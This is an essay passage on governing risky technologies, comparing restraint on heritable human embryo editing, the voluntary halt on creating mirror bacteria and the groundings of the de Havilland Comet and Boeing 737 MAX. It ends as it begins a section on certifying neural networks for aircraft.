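On 26 November 2018, just before a second summit opened in Hong Kong, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited. Their father had HIV, and the edit targeted CCR5, a gene for a protein that the virus uses to enter cells. Chinese guidelines already prohibited such work, according to *The Ethics of Human Embryo Editing via CRISPR-Cas9 Technology*. He Jiankui had kept the work largely secret, so scientists who might have objected had little chance to. MIT Technology Review judged that the 2015 statement had done no good.

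The National Academies' *Statement by the Organizing Committee of the Second International Summit* (2018) called the claim "deeply disturbing" and listed flaws including an inadequate medical reason, a badly designed protocol, poor protection of the research subjects and a lack of transparency. A Chinese court later sentenced He to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan, about $430,000. According to Scientific American's *Report of gene-edited human embryos sparks worries about the technology’s future uses*, the court also revealed that a third edited child had been born.

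The punishment was severe enough to warn others, but the experiment taught scientists very little about safety. He Jiankui told the *New York Times* in January 2026 that the three children were healthy, but no independent expert has evaluated them. Three births with no published follow-up cannot show that embryo editing is safe, yet the biomedical engineer Krishanu Saha told *Scientific American* that some people take them as a demonstration that it is.

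### A moratorium or a route to first use

The Hong Kong organisers still considered clinical use irresponsible but wrote that it was time to define a "translational pathway" towards trials. In March 2019 the geneticist Eric Lander and colleagues from seven countries, including the CRISPR pioneers Emmanuelle Charpentier and Feng Zhang, instead called in *Nature* for a temporary global moratorium on making genetically modified children. Under their plan, governments would voluntarily commit to approving heritable editing only if certain conditions were met. Laboratory research and somatic treatments could continue.

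The US National Institutes of Health endorsed the plan, but others objected. Sarah Norcross, director of the British charity Progress Educational Trust, called a moratorium "neither necessary nor useful" in *Call for temporary ban on heritable genome editing in humans*, an article in BioNews, which her charity publishes. She argued that it would not have deterred He, who had acted secretly and against a clear consensus. That month, a World Health Organization committee called heritable editing irresponsible but did not recommend a moratorium.

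Norcross is probably right about He. But a formal ban would restrict companies much more than it would have restricted one determined researcher, because companies have to raise money, hire embryologists and find clinics, and they can do little of that in secret.

*Germline genome editing* raises another objection, that a moratorium or hard law would fail on its own, partly because countries differ in their aims and in how they enforce rules. Many scientists preferred pressure from journals, funders and professional societies. *Points to consider in the development of national human genome editing policy* accepts that these "soft tools" matter, but doubts that countries with strict prohibitions, such as Australia, would hand their authority to such bodies.

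In 2020, an international commission led by the American academies and the Royal Society set out how heritable genome editing could proceed. It said nobody should attempt a pregnancy with edited embryos until researchers could reliably make precise changes without unwanted ones. The first uses should then be to prevent serious single-gene diseases in the children of couples who have little or no chance of having a healthy, genetically related child any other way. The edit should replace the harmful variant with a version already common in the population.

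Few couples would qualify, because embryo screening already helps most families with inherited disease. If both parents carry one copy of a recessive disease gene, which causes illness only in people with two copies, on average three in four of their embryos will be free of the disease, and a clinic can identify those by testing. All of a couple's embryos are affected only in unusual cases, such as when both parents have the disease. The commission's route was more exact than the conditions of 2015, but it offered a company very few customers.

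### Companies enter

In May 2025 the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, the International Society for Cell and Gene Therapy (ISCT) and the American Society of Gene and Cell Therapy called for a ten-year global moratorium on heritable editing. Bruce Levine, a past president of ISCT, said in the Alliance's *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium* (2025) that the field lacked the tools to make such editing safe "now and for at least the next 10 years". The organisations wanted stronger legal bans, no academic or financial rewards for unsanctioned work, and limits on access to the necessary equipment and materials.

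The organisations represent developers of somatic treatments, and they also warned that premature use of heritable editing could damage the credibility of genomic medicine as a whole. Part of the industry therefore has a commercial reason to support restraint. But their call for a moratorium has no legal force, as BioNews' *International call for moratorium on genome editing of the human germline* points out.

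That August the entrepreneur Cathy Tie announced a company called Manhattan Project, the first to say publicly that it planned to try to make gene-edited babies. She told NPR (2025) that she wanted to do it "in the light, with transparency and with good intentions", and that the name reflected the scale of her aim to end genetic disease. Other founders have joined her, and some people in the field talk of making children taller or more intelligent, according to OPB (2026). In November 2025 the three organisations restated their position in ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Reaffirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing* (2025), citing commercial efforts to "normalize" heritable editing.

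Smith and Hunt (2026), in *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing*, repeated the call in August 2026, citing a lack of medical need, unproven safety, and unresolved ethical and governance questions. They asked for a halt of at least ten years, lasting until legal frameworks existed and society had reached a consensus. The passing of ten years would therefore not be enough to end the halt, which again raises the problem of deciding when a consensus exists.

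The technical case for waiting has weakened somewhat. In June 2026 Egli's team reported using base editing on human embryos. A base editor nicks one strand of DNA and changes a single letter, so it avoids the double-strand break that had caused earlier embryos to lose chromosomes. The team altered a gene that affects cholesterol and two that produce fetal haemoglobin, and found no chromosomal abnormalities or large deletions. But most of the edited embryos were still mosaic, and embryos stopped developing when the researchers supplied the editor as RNA instead of a finished protein. The team called clinical use premature.

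Alexis Komor, a gene-editing researcher in San Diego, told Scientific American that a "gentleman's agreement" had limited embryo editing in American universities and that the Columbia team may have broken it. If so, the agreement was stricter than anything the summits had called for, since nobody intended to use these embryos to start a pregnancy. Chinese researchers had used base editing on embryos since 2017, and a team led from Cambridge published a study funded mainly by Wellcome the same month (University of Cambridge, 2026). Komor has a stronger case for worrying about what comes next, because the next stage of Egli's research has a commercial sponsor.

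### What has kept edited embryos out of clinics

Nobody has publicly confirmed another birth from an edited embryo since the three in He Jiankui's experiment. The strongest obstacle to more is the law. The United States, much of Europe and many other countries prohibit heritable editing, and China later made it a crime to implant an edited embryo. But *Technology-responsive regulation for genome editing* notes that no comprehensive global treaty exists and that international guidance depends on national governments to carry it out. *Heritable Genome Editing in a Global Context* repeats an older warning about "regulatory havens", countries with lax rules that might attract clinics and patients. Even one such country could give them a way around the bans elsewhere.

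The American ban on trials of heritable genome editing lasts only as long as Congress keeps renewing it, because it rests on a clause in annual spending laws. The clause keeps the FDA from considering applications for such trials. Some observers told NPR that the rules could change because the Trump administration dislikes regulation and supports fertility treatment.

For three decades Congress has barred federal money for research that creates or destroys human embryos, with a few narrow exceptions. The ban slows the work, but unfortunately it also leaves researchers dependent on charities and companies. Company involvement does not always suppress bad news. Employees of Genomic Prediction, an embryo-testing company, helped to write the EYS paper, which warned against clinical use. Nucleus Genomics, which will support Egli's next stage, has a more direct interest in the outcome. It screens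 embryos for disease and for genes linked to height and intelligence. Its head of communications told Zimmer that the company saw itself as "a natural pathway" for bringing such technologies into clinics.

Professional disapproval has also become a weaker deterrent. An academic who edits a baby can lose their job, grants and access to journals, but a founder with private investors needs these much less. The societies' proposal to restrict equipment and materials might work better against a company, if suppliers cooperated.

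Small demand and good alternatives have probably done as much as any rule to hold back heritable editing. The geneticist Fyodor Urnov argues that screening embryos during ordinary IVF makes far more sense than using a new technique with so many open questions. Nathan Treff of Nucleus replies that editing could rescue embryos that patients would otherwise discard, which matters to couples who produce only a few. Urnov expects the larger market to be parents who want to improve their children. For now, biology limits what a company could sell them. Egli thinks it may be possible to edit three to five genes in one embryo, but many human traits depend on hundreds or thousands.

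## Mirror bacteria: stopping before the technology exists

Gene-edited children became possible before most countries had decided how to prevent them. Biologists have tried to stop mirror bacteria much earlier, before anyone can make one. A mirror bacterium would be a cell built from mirror images of the molecules that all known life uses. In *Confronting risks of mirror life*, Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024) asked the world not to create one. Some of them had hoped to do so themselves.

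### What a mirror bacterium would be

Many molecules come in two forms that mirror each other, like left and right hands. Both forms have the same atoms joined in the same order, but turning one never makes it match the other. Chemists call this handedness chirality. Life almost exclusively uses "right-handed" sugars in DNA and RNA and "left-handed" amino acids in proteins. Handedness matters because the molecules in a cell work by fitting together. In Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*, the synthetic biologist Katarzyna Adamala compares them to gloves, since a left glove won't fit a right hand.

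A mirror bacterium would have every one of these molecules reversed. With suitable food and no other organisms around, it would live exactly as its ordinary counterpart does. Evolution works in small steps and cannot reverse all of a cell's molecules at once, so a mirror bacterium could only come from a laboratory.

Chemists already make individual mirror molecules. The body's enzymes can't easily break these down, so they last longer than ordinary ones, and Zimmer (2024) describes efforts to turn them into drugs for diseases from HIV to Alzheimer's. In 2022 Yuan Xu and Ting Zhu of Westlake University in China made mirror enzymes that copy mirror genes into mirror RNA. Other biologists are trying to build ordinary cells from non-living parts, so far without success. Progress in both fields could eventually make mirror bacteria possible, though neither field requires them.

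### Why it might escape natural defences

The case for thinking such a cell dangerous has several steps, and the evidence for some is much better than for others.

Ordinary bacteria are known to enter the body all the time through small wounds and the slightly leaky linings of the gut and lungs, and mirror bacteria would presumably get in the same way. A healthy immune system usually kills ordinary bacteria that get in, but it first has to recognise them, largely by the shape of their molecules. Adamala and colleagues infer that it would respond only weakly to the reversed shapes of mirror bacteria's molecules.

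Experiments support part of this inference. Immune cells normally cut foreign proteins into pieces and display them, which helps start antibody production. Mirror proteins resist this cutting and do not reliably provoke antibodies. But these experiments used isolated proteins, and a whole bacterium might give the immune system more to detect.

The bacteria would also need food, and many nutrients in the body would have the wrong handedness for them. But some nutrients have no handedness, and in laboratory experiments common bacteria such as *E. coli* can grow well on these alone. The group judges that animals' bodies and many natural environments contain enough of these nutrients for mirror bacteria to grow. Nobody knows how fast they would grow there. If they multiplied unchecked inside an animal, they would probably make it ill and might kill it, but this too is an inference. Plants and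 invertebrates seem to have similar weaknesses, although researchers know less about their immune systems.

Outside the body, viruses called phages kill many bacteria. They would almost certainly fail against mirror bacteria, because a phage needs its host's machinery to read its genes, and a mirror cell's machinery could not. The group is less sure that microbes that eat bacteria, or the antibiotics that rival microbes release, would also fail.

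The biggest unknown is how mirror bacteria would fare in the wild, where they would have fewer enemies but also less usable food. The group could not rule out that they would invade many ecosystems and cause lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans. Michael Kay, a biochemist in the group, said in a statement quoted by IFLScience that they lacked the information for "a definitive estimate of what the risk would be".

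According to the WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026), only a few existing antibiotics would work against mirror bacteria, and there would be no vaccine. Researchers could probably develop new drugs and vaccines for people later, but protecting every vulnerable species would likely be impossible.

### From a promising project to a warning

Scientists had known about the possible danger for decades. *Opening remarks* (Smith, 2025) recounts that a 1992 letter in *Science* warned that mirror life would be immune to attack from normal life and told anyone planning to make it to consider this first. Even so, in February 2019 about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met in Virginia to think of exciting, high-risk projects for the US National Science Foundation, and mirror bacteria emerged as a compelling candidate, according to *No one's sure if synthetic mirror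 life will kill us all* (Ornes, 2026). Particle News reports that the foundation awarded two related grants that year, totaling nearly $4 million, to the University of California, San Diego, and Yale.

Also in 2019, the grant-maker Open Philanthropy began funding the MIT biologist Kevin Esvelt to study biosecurity, including, according to Ornes, the risks of mirror life. Five years later, Esvelt was one of the 38 scientists in nine countries who signed the *Science* article. Other signatories included the genome researchers George Church and Craig Venter and the Nobel laureates Jack Szostak and Gregory Winter. Most of the group had at first doubted that mirror bacteria could pose major risks. Adamala had been working towards a mirror cell but gave it up after studying the dangers.

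The article appeared with a 299-page technical report. The article's signatories recommended banning research aimed at creating mirror bacteria, and that funders state publicly that they would not fund it. They also wanted to prevent anyone from making a complete mirror genome, or a set of mirror proteins large enough to build a cell. They suggested monitoring sales of the building blocks of mirror DNA and RNA, and passing further laws.

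They did not want new restrictions on making mirror molecules for drugs or laboratory research, and they thought most work on ordinary synthetic cells should continue. They also proposed open, international research on how mirror molecules affect the immune system and on ways to detect mirror bacteria. None of this research would require building mirror bacteria.

Adamala and colleagues rejected the use of bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory, the solution that had ended the Asilomar moratorium. A weakened mirror bacterium might evolve to no longer depend on the laboratory, or escape through human error. Even if neither happened, other people could copy the method and leave out the safeguards.

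The scientists who called for restraint want it to continue until there is "compelling evidence" that mirror life would not pose extraordinary dangers, so the burden of proof falls on anyone who wants to build it. Experiments with mirror molecules could supply some of that evidence, for instance by showing that immune systems cope better than expected. But they could not show how a living organism would spread through an ecosystem, and a field test would require the release that the group wants to prevent. The condition may therefore be almost impossible to meet in full. The signatories would probably accept that, since they see little reason to build the organism at all.

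They judged the capability to be at least a decade away. Other estimates run from ten to 30 years, and The Scientist's *Mirror Microbes Could End All Life on Earth* adds a cost of about half a billion dollars. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, by Glickstein and colleagues, published by the research organisation RAND in November 2026, still gives ten to 30 years. Zimmer had reported the same range two years earlier, and since it has not shrunk, it is better read as a rough guess.

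### Many meetings and no binding rule

Scientists and officials discussed the warning at a series of meetings. The British government's chief scientific adviser chaired a roundtable in January 2025. At the anniversary meeting at Asilomar the following month, nobody argued that the benefits of creating mirror life outweighed the risks. More than 150 experts met at the Institut Pasteur in Paris in June, and the US National Academies held a workshop in September. Another American meeting that year drew more than 125 participants, but according to the University of Kent's *A New Social Compact to Grapple with Mirror Life* (2025), they discussed how governance might develop alongside the science and did not debate whether such work should ever happen.

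In February 2026 the WHO said that mirror life could plausibly cause catastrophic harm and offered few foreseeable benefits. In March the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board, in *Mirror Life*, called for "red lines" and suggested a dedicated global forum to define them before mirror life becomes feasible. The Carnegie Endowment's Mirror Life Policy Working Group has been drafting recommendations for governments and scientific institutions.

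These bodies are less independent of one another than they may appear. The Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, an organisation set up to promote discussion of the risk, asked the National Academies to hold their workshop, co-hosted the Paris meeting and supported the meeting with 125 participants. It also provides the secretariat for Carnegie's group. Two of that group's four co-chairs signed the *Science* article, as did a co-author of RAND's guide. The WHO's account follows the article closely, in places word for word. It is normal for a small field to spread a warning this way, but most of these statements rely on one analysis, so a mistake in it would affect them all.

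No treaty, and apparently no national law, specifically bans creating a mirror organism. The WHO refers governments to its voluntary guidance framework on risky biological research. The UK Government's *Mirror life* (2025) records the views of roundtable participants and is expressly not government policy. John Glass, a synthetic biologist who signed the article, has urged a legal ban.

Funders can act without a law. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation refuses to pay for the creation of mirror organisms, according to Particle News. In 2024 it also made a grant towards discussions of the threat, according to its *Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund* page. But a government or a rich individual could pay for the creation of mirror organisms instead.

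So far the voluntary restraint seems to have held. Experts writing for Think Global Health said that, to their knowledge, all research aimed at mirror bacteria had stopped. Ireland (2026), in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, likewise found no group known to be working on them in July 2026. Both could have missed a secret project, though at this stage it would face the same technical obstacles as an open one.

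### Objections

Some scientists think the danger is too speculative to justify so much alarm. Richard Robinson, who studies the handedness of materials at Cornell University, said in *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* (Cara, 2026) that nobody knows whether mirror organisms would be viable, competitive or stable outside very controlled conditions. Another expert in the same article took the threat "not at all" seriously because no one had come close to making mirror life.

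The signatories agree that nobody is close to creating mirror bacteria. They see this as a reason to act now, while no one would have to dismantle a laboratory or withdraw a product. Because they concede that their analysis is uncertain, their case depends heavily on how little the world would lose by holding back. The main practical use anyone has proposed for mirror bacteria is producing mirror drugs, which chemists can make in other ways. If the benefit is that small, even a modest chance of global catastrophe is enough to justify holding back. The argument would weaken if mirror drugs became important and chemists could not make them cheaply.

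Andrew Ellington, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, thinks the alarm has come too early and that mirror organisms would be at a disadvantage when competing with other organisms. Adamala and colleagues accept that mirror bacteria would have more trouble finding food, but reply that having fewer predators might make up for it. Neither side yet knows which effect would be larger. The disadvantage Ellington describes would make a worldwide invasion less likely, but it wouldn't rule out infections in people, because a bacterium that competes poorly in soil might still grow in a body that failed to fight it.

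Others worry that a ban would hamper useful research on mirror molecules. The experts at the British roundtable wanted regulators to distinguish clearly between mirror components and anything able to copy itself. That would protect most current work, since mirror proteins cannot multiply. The distinction is harder to apply to a mirror ribosome. Ribosomes are the structures that assemble proteins in cells, and a mirror version might make mirror proteins for drugs much more easily than chemists can. It could not reproduce, but building one would bring scientists closer to making a mirror cell. The WHO reports that some scientists think no one should build a mirror ribosome, and discussions continue about which enabling technologies, if any, researchers should avoid. The critics have a strong point here, because a rule strict enough to keep mirror cells far out of reach would probably also block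 some useful research.

A long public report on a possible catastrophe could also give a hostile state or a terrorist group an idea it would not otherwise have had. But the idea had been in print since 1992, and nobody can yet carry it out. Without a public warning, funders could have gone on paying for the work without knowing the risk, as they were doing in 2019. Publicity is more dangerous if the technology becomes cheap, and the UN board expects continued progress to allow more people to attempt it. Warning people early, while leaving out practical detail, therefore seems safer than waiting.

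### Why restraint came easily

Hardly anyone had to give up much to stop. There was no product, no company had promised one to investors, and only a few laboratories had taken an interest. The two American grants of 2019 came to less than one per cent of the estimated cost of creating a mirror bacterium. Researchers who dropped the goal could continue their careers and use most of their expertise by working on mirror molecules or ordinary synthetic cells.

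The warning was also more credible because some of the scientists who gave it had wanted to build mirror bacteria. Outsiders might have seemed ignorant of the science or hostile to it. When these scientists withdrew, the effort lost several of the people most likely to succeed.

Mirror bacteria partly escape Collingridge's dilemma, in which people learn of a technology's harms only once it has become hard to control. Biologists understand molecular handedness well enough to predict some of the harm a mirror cell would cause before anyone makes one. The prediction is incomplete, but the 1992 letter shows that a rough version was available long before anyone had a serious plan to build such a cell. Researchers who had hoped to build one held back only after a detailed analysis convinced them of the danger.

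All this makes the case a weak test of whether scientists will give up something valuable. So far they have given up an organism that they could not have made for at least a decade. The mirror ribosome will be a harder test, because it would be a tool that drug developers might want to buy.

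## Grounding aircraft after crashes: the Comet and the Boeing 737 MAX

Biologists agreed not to make mirror bacteria at least a decade before anyone could. Stopping an airliner is harder, because by the time a hidden fault appears, airlines have bought the aircraft and passengers have booked seats on it. Yet governments grounded the de Havilland Comet in 1954 and the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019, and kept both out of airline service until engineers had dealt with the fault. They could do this because an airliner needs certification, official approval that it meets safety requirements, before it can carry passengers. The authority that grants this approval can also withdraw it. In both cases, the authorities used this power only after a second crash.

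### Flying again without a cause

The Comet, built by the British company de Havilland, was the first jet airliner to carry passengers. It entered service with the British Overseas Airways Corporation (BOAC) on 2 May 1952. The Comet had to cruise above 35,000 feet for its jet engines to be economical, about twice as high as other airliners of the time. The difference in pressure between the cabin and the thin air outside was therefore about 50% greater than usual. On each flight, the cabin's aluminium skin stretched and then relaxed during the descent. Metal that goes through many such cycles can crack under a load it would easily bear once, a process called fatigue.

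De Havilland knew that it was going beyond existing experience. The official rules required a test at one and a third times the working pressure, but the company tested cabin sections at twice the working pressure. Its engineers and the regulators believed that a cabin that survived this would not fail from fatigue in service. In 1953, when experts began to doubt that assumption, de Havilland pressurised the front section it had already tested about 16,000 more times before the skin cracked at the corner of a window. The result seemed reassuring because the company expected a Comet to make about 10,000 flights in its life.

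On 10 January 1954 a Comet climbing out of Rome broke up near the island of Elba, killing all 35 people on board. BOAC immediately suspended its Comet passenger services, although the minister responsible had left the aircraft's certificate in force. According to the Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation's *Report of the Court of Inquiry into the Accidents to Comet G-ALYP* (1955), a committee from the airline, the manufacturer and the Air Registration Board, which handled certification, then listed possible causes. These included vibrating control surfaces, gusts, wing fatigue and an engine fire, which the committee thought most likely. The 1953 test had persuaded de Havilland's designers that cabin fatigue was not a concern.

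Engineers modified the Comet to deal with everything on the list. The minister's safety advisers admitted that nobody had found the cause of the crash, but recommended a return to normal service because "everything humanly possible" had been done. Flights resumed on 23 March. Sixteen days later another Comet, also climbing after leaving Rome, broke up near Naples, killing all 21 people on board. BOAC stopped its Comet flights again, and by 12 April the minister had withdrawn the certificate from every Comet.

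The condition for ending the first suspension was poor, because the modifications could protect the Comet only against causes the committee had imagined. The airline could also have waited for more evidence. The navy was still raising wreckage off Elba, and the front of the cabin reached investigators a week after the second crash. In the committee's defence, nobody in March expected the navy to recover as much as it did. Investigators also came to suspect the cabin mainly because the two crashes were similar, so they might not have found the answer quickly even if the airline had waited longer.

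### What the water tank showed

Arnold Hall, who ran the government's Royal Aircraft Establishment at Farnborough, decided on 18 April to test a whole cabin. His engineers put a Comet that had made 1,230 pressurised flights into a specially built tank. They filled the cabin and the tank with water, pumped more water into the cabin until the pressure matched that of a flight, then let the extra water out. They also bent the wings to imitate gusts. They used water because it barely compresses, so a burst would do little damage. A cabin full of air would have exploded like a 500-pound bomb and destroyed the evidence.

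After 1,830 of these simulated flights, 3,060 flights in all, the cabin split at the corner of a window. The Elba aircraft had made 1,290 flights when it crashed, and the Naples aircraft 900. This difference from the test result was not surprising, because the number of cycles that nominally identical structures survive under high stress can vary by a factor of nine or more.

The Air Registration Board's chief technical officer objected that the tank test alone showed only that fatigue was possible. Investigators dropped wooden models of the Comet from a balloon to see how the pieces would fall, and worked out that parts of the cabin might lie some distance from the main wreckage. An Italian fishing boat then trawled up better evidence, a piece of the cabin roof with signs of fatigue at a bolt hole beside the corner of a window. Investigators traced the first fracture in the Elba aircraft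 to this piece. They recovered too little of the Naples aircraft to prove that it had failed for the same reason.

De Havilland's earlier fatigue test was misleading because the company had already used the same cabin section for a strength test. That test, at twice the working pressure, permanently stretched the metal at the window corners. When the pressure fell, the surrounding metal sprang back and squeezed the stretched areas, so they were under less tension when the cabin was next pressurized. This made the section more resistant to fatigue than any Comet in service. Stiff bulkheads at the ends of the section may also have changed the stress around the windows. The company had calculated an average stress of 28,000 pounds per square inch near the corners, but the peak was probably over 40,000.

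The court decided that de Havilland had followed good practice for the time and was not to blame. In February 1955 the minister told Parliament that the original Comets would need "extensive and costly modifications" to carry airline passengers again (Hansard, 1955). The FAA's *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1* describes a British rule of 1956 that required manufacturers to fatigue-test a complete cabin not already used for strength tests. A redesigned Comet returned to airline service four years after the grounding. By then de Havilland had lost much of its lead, and the Boeing 707 and other jets were competing for its customers.

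### MCAS and what Boeing expected of pilots

The Boeing 737 MAX entered service in 2017 as the latest version of an airliner first certified half a century earlier. Boeing was competing with Airbus's A320neo and wanted pilots of older 737s to be able to switch to the MAX with little extra training. But the MAX had larger engines in a different position, which made it less stable in some conditions. To address this, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS).

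MCAS responded to the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. If this angle becomes too large, the wing loses lift. When a sensor showed a dangerously large angle, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. The MAX had two of these sensors, but MCAS relied on only one at a time, so a single faulty sensor could make it force the nose down repeatedly during a normal climb.

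Boeing expected pilots to correct any such failure. Federal guidance assumed they would react within four seconds, but in a simulator in 2012 one of Boeing's test pilots took more than ten seconds and judged the result "catastrophic". This is one of the main findings of *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), an investigation by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. The staff found no evidence that Boeing had shared the test result with the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, although no rule required it to. Boeing also left MCAS out of pilots' manuals, with the FAA's agreement.

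The FAA authorised Boeing employees to do much of its certification work. In 2013 one of them agreed with a plan to describe MCAS as part of an existing system, which would avoid closer scrutiny and additional pilot training. In 2016 another raised concerns within Boeing about MCAS activating repeatedly and about faulty sensor readings, but did not tell the FAA. As a result, the FAA approved the aircraft without fully understanding MCAS, which could overpower the pilots.

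Britain's Air Registration Board had also delegated inspection of the Comet to manufacturers' own inspectors, under its supervision, and the 1955 court approved of the system because it gave manufacturers a sense of responsibility. But neither de Havilland nor the regulators knew that the Comet's fatigue test was unreliable, whereas some of Boeing's employees had information about MCAS that the FAA lacked. More direct inspection would probably not have saved the Comet, but it might have exposed the problem with MCAS.

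On 29 October 2018 a faulty sensor triggered MCAS more than 20 times on Lion Air flight 610, which crashed into the sea off Indonesia and killed all 189 people on board. A different crew had faced the same problem in the same aircraft the day before. They survived because an off-duty pilot in the cockpit told them to cut electrical power to the stabiliser. The captain did not record this step in the maintenance log, so the next crew did not know about it.

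### Fifteen more crashes

The FAA responded on 7 November with an emergency directive reminding pilots how to handle a stabiliser that moves on its own. In December its engineers estimated that if Boeing never changed MCAS, the fleet would have 15.4 fatal accidents over its lifetime, killing more than 2,900 people. They assumed that the fleet would eventually reach 4,800 aircraft and that one pilot in a hundred would fail to react correctly even with the directive in force. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure gives the fleet's lifetime as 30 years, while Marco Eagle's *FAA had predicted Boeing 737 Max would have 15 more fatal crashes* (2019) gives about 45.

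The FAA must at least issue a directive for any result above 0.02, according to The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA's faulty 737 MAX risk assessment*, so the MAX's figure was 770 times the threshold. Robert Jones, a former FAA safety engineer, told the newspaper that the method "takes something that's really qualitative and makes it look quantitative". He is right that the figure's precision is misleading, but a result a hundred times smaller would still have exceeded the threshold.

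The FAA nevertheless let the MAX fly because it expected Boeing to have new software by July 2019 and thought informed pilots could cope until then. A rough calculation shows why this may have seemed acceptable. If the 15.4 accidents were spread evenly over 4,800 aircraft flying for 30 years, there would be about one for every 9,000 years of flying by a single aircraft. With fewer than 400 in service, the chance of another crash before July would have been two or three per cent.

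That chance depended on the assumption about pilots, which had little support. The crew of one Lion Air flight had lost control, and the crew of the other had needed help from a third pilot. Neither crew had seen the FAA's directive, so the flights could not prove the assumption wrong, but they were a good reason to test it. If the FAA had known of Boeing's ten-second simulator result, it would have had another reason. Delegated certification thus made it harder for the FAA to judge the danger even after the first crash.

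The FAA and Boeing defended the decision in several ways. Stephen Dickson, who later became head of the FAA, told Congress that the agency had not really known the root cause at the time. But he afterwards wrote that it had known after the Lion Air crash that MCAS had responded to a faulty sensor. Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of safety, said the cockpit design relied on pilots to intervene. He also said he did not know the details of the risk analysis, and the House committee could not establish which senior officials had seen it. Boeing said the FAA had agreed that the interim measures "sufficed to allow continued operation", as quoted in TravelPulse's *Document Shows FAA Predicted More Fatal Boeing 737 MAX Crashes*.

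Commercial pressure is easier to see at Boeing than at the FAA. In late November a Boeing official told American Airlines pilots that the software fix might take about six weeks. The company delivered nearly 150 MAXs between the two crashes, and in January it proposed the lowest level of training for the revised MCAS, under which pilots would only have to read about it. The House committee accuses the FAA of "regulatory capture", meaning that it had come to serve the industry it regulated. The accusation is plausible, because FAA managers had overruled their own safety experts in Boeing's favour on other design questions, but the committee did not show that Boeing had persuaded them to keep the MAX flying.

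### Three days in March

Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed six minutes after take-off on 10 March 2019, killing all 157 people on board and bringing the death toll from the two crashes to 346. A faulty sensor had again triggered MCAS. Ethiopian Airlines grounded its remaining MAXs that day, and on 11 March China became the first country to ground the aircraft. By the end of 12 March, Australia, Singapore, Malaysia, Britain and the European Union had done the same.

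That evening the FAA still saw "no basis to order grounding the aircraft", and said other regulators had sent it no data that would justify doing so. It wanted evidence that the crashes had a common cause before it grounded the MAX. Other regulators thought two similar crashes in less than five months were enough reason to ground the aircraft until there was evidence that it was safe.

The FAA was proud of its reliance on data. It told Congress in *Status of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2019) that only one airline passenger had died in an accident in the United States in ten years and more than 90 million flights. The record was impressive, but most of it came from aircraft without MCAS. By March the FAA also had its own projection of further crashes, so it already knew something about the risk.

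Canada grounded the MAX on 13 March. That same morning, Boeing showed Bahrami the flight paths of the two aircraft laid over each other and described a part from the Ethiopian crash site. The part showed that the wing flaps had been retracted, as they must be for MCAS to operate. Bahrami then advised the acting head of the FAA to ground the fleet, and the order came at three o'clock that afternoon.

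### Twenty months on the ground

The American grounding lasted until 18 November 2020. Boeing had to change MCAS so that it compared both sensors and could no longer push the nose down repeatedly. Airlines had to install the new software, and pilots had to complete new training, including time in a simulator. The FAA also ordered changes to wiring that had played no part in the crashes. Reviewers had found other problems during the grounding, which is partly why the repair took 20 months instead of the weeks Boeing had expected. Regulators elsewhere made their own decisions, and Chinese airlines did not resume MAX flights until January 2023.

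The grounding cost Boeing about $20 billion directly and, by one estimate, another $60 billion indirectly. Customers cancelled 183 MAX orders in 2019, and Boeing halted production in January 2020. The pandemic soon reduced demand for all airliners, so the grounding did not cause all of Boeing's later losses. The cost of the grounding gave Boeing a strong reason to resist it, but was also far greater than the cost of using a second sensor from the start. By October 2026 Boeing had delivered more than 2,500 MAXs.

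### Why the groundings held

In each case the first crash was a warning event, an accident that makes a danger visible, but it did not lead the authorities to withdraw the aircraft. Knowledge of the cause does not alone explain these decisions. BOAC stopped flying the Comet without knowing what was wrong, and resumed flights before finding out. The FAA knew the main cause of the Lion Air crash within weeks, and this seems to have made it more willing to let the MAX fly, since a known fault with a repair on the way looked manageable. After a second crash in each case, the decision to let the aircraft fly was impossible to defend.

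Once regulators decided to act, they could ground every MAX quickly. At the time of the second crash there were only 387 of them, all registered and flown by 59 airlines that needed official permission. No single regulator controlled the whole fleet, but national authorities had grounded almost all of it within three days. An airline that grounded its MAXs therefore did not have to worry for long that competitors would keep flying theirs. Boeing could still lose sales to a competitor, because Airbus could keep selling its aircraft, just as Boeing could sell the 707 while de Havilland redesigned the Comet.

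Investigators had found a specific fault, so the groundings could also end once engineers had repaired it and tested the repair. No one had to prove that flying was safe in general. Having a specific fault to fix gave the manufacturers a reason to cooperate, since better evidence would get their aircraft back into service. It also gave regulators a clearer basis for their decision than the list of imagined causes had in March 1954.

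The FAA acted much faster in January 2024, when a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in flight. Nobody died, but the next day the agency grounded aircraft with the same kind of panel. The danger was easier to recognise than a software fault, and airlines could check for it by inspecting each aircraft. The grounding lasted 20 days.

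## Neural networks in aircraft: how certification slows their use

Regulators grounded the Comet and the 737 MAX after people had died, but certification can hold a technology back before it flies. Neural networks, the programs behind most modern AI, learn their behaviour from examples, and there is no accepted way to show that one is safe enough to control an airliner. Aircraft makers have therefore largely kept them out of functions where a failure could kill people, although no authority has declared a moratorium on them.

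### How regulators approve flight software

Engineers first ask what would happen if a function failed. They grade the failure as having no effect on safety or as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic. A catastrophic failure, which would normally destroy the aircraft and kill people on board, has to be so unlikely that nobody expects it "in the entire lifetime of all aircraft of one type", as quoted in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025). Engineers usually take this to mean about one failure in a billion flight hours.

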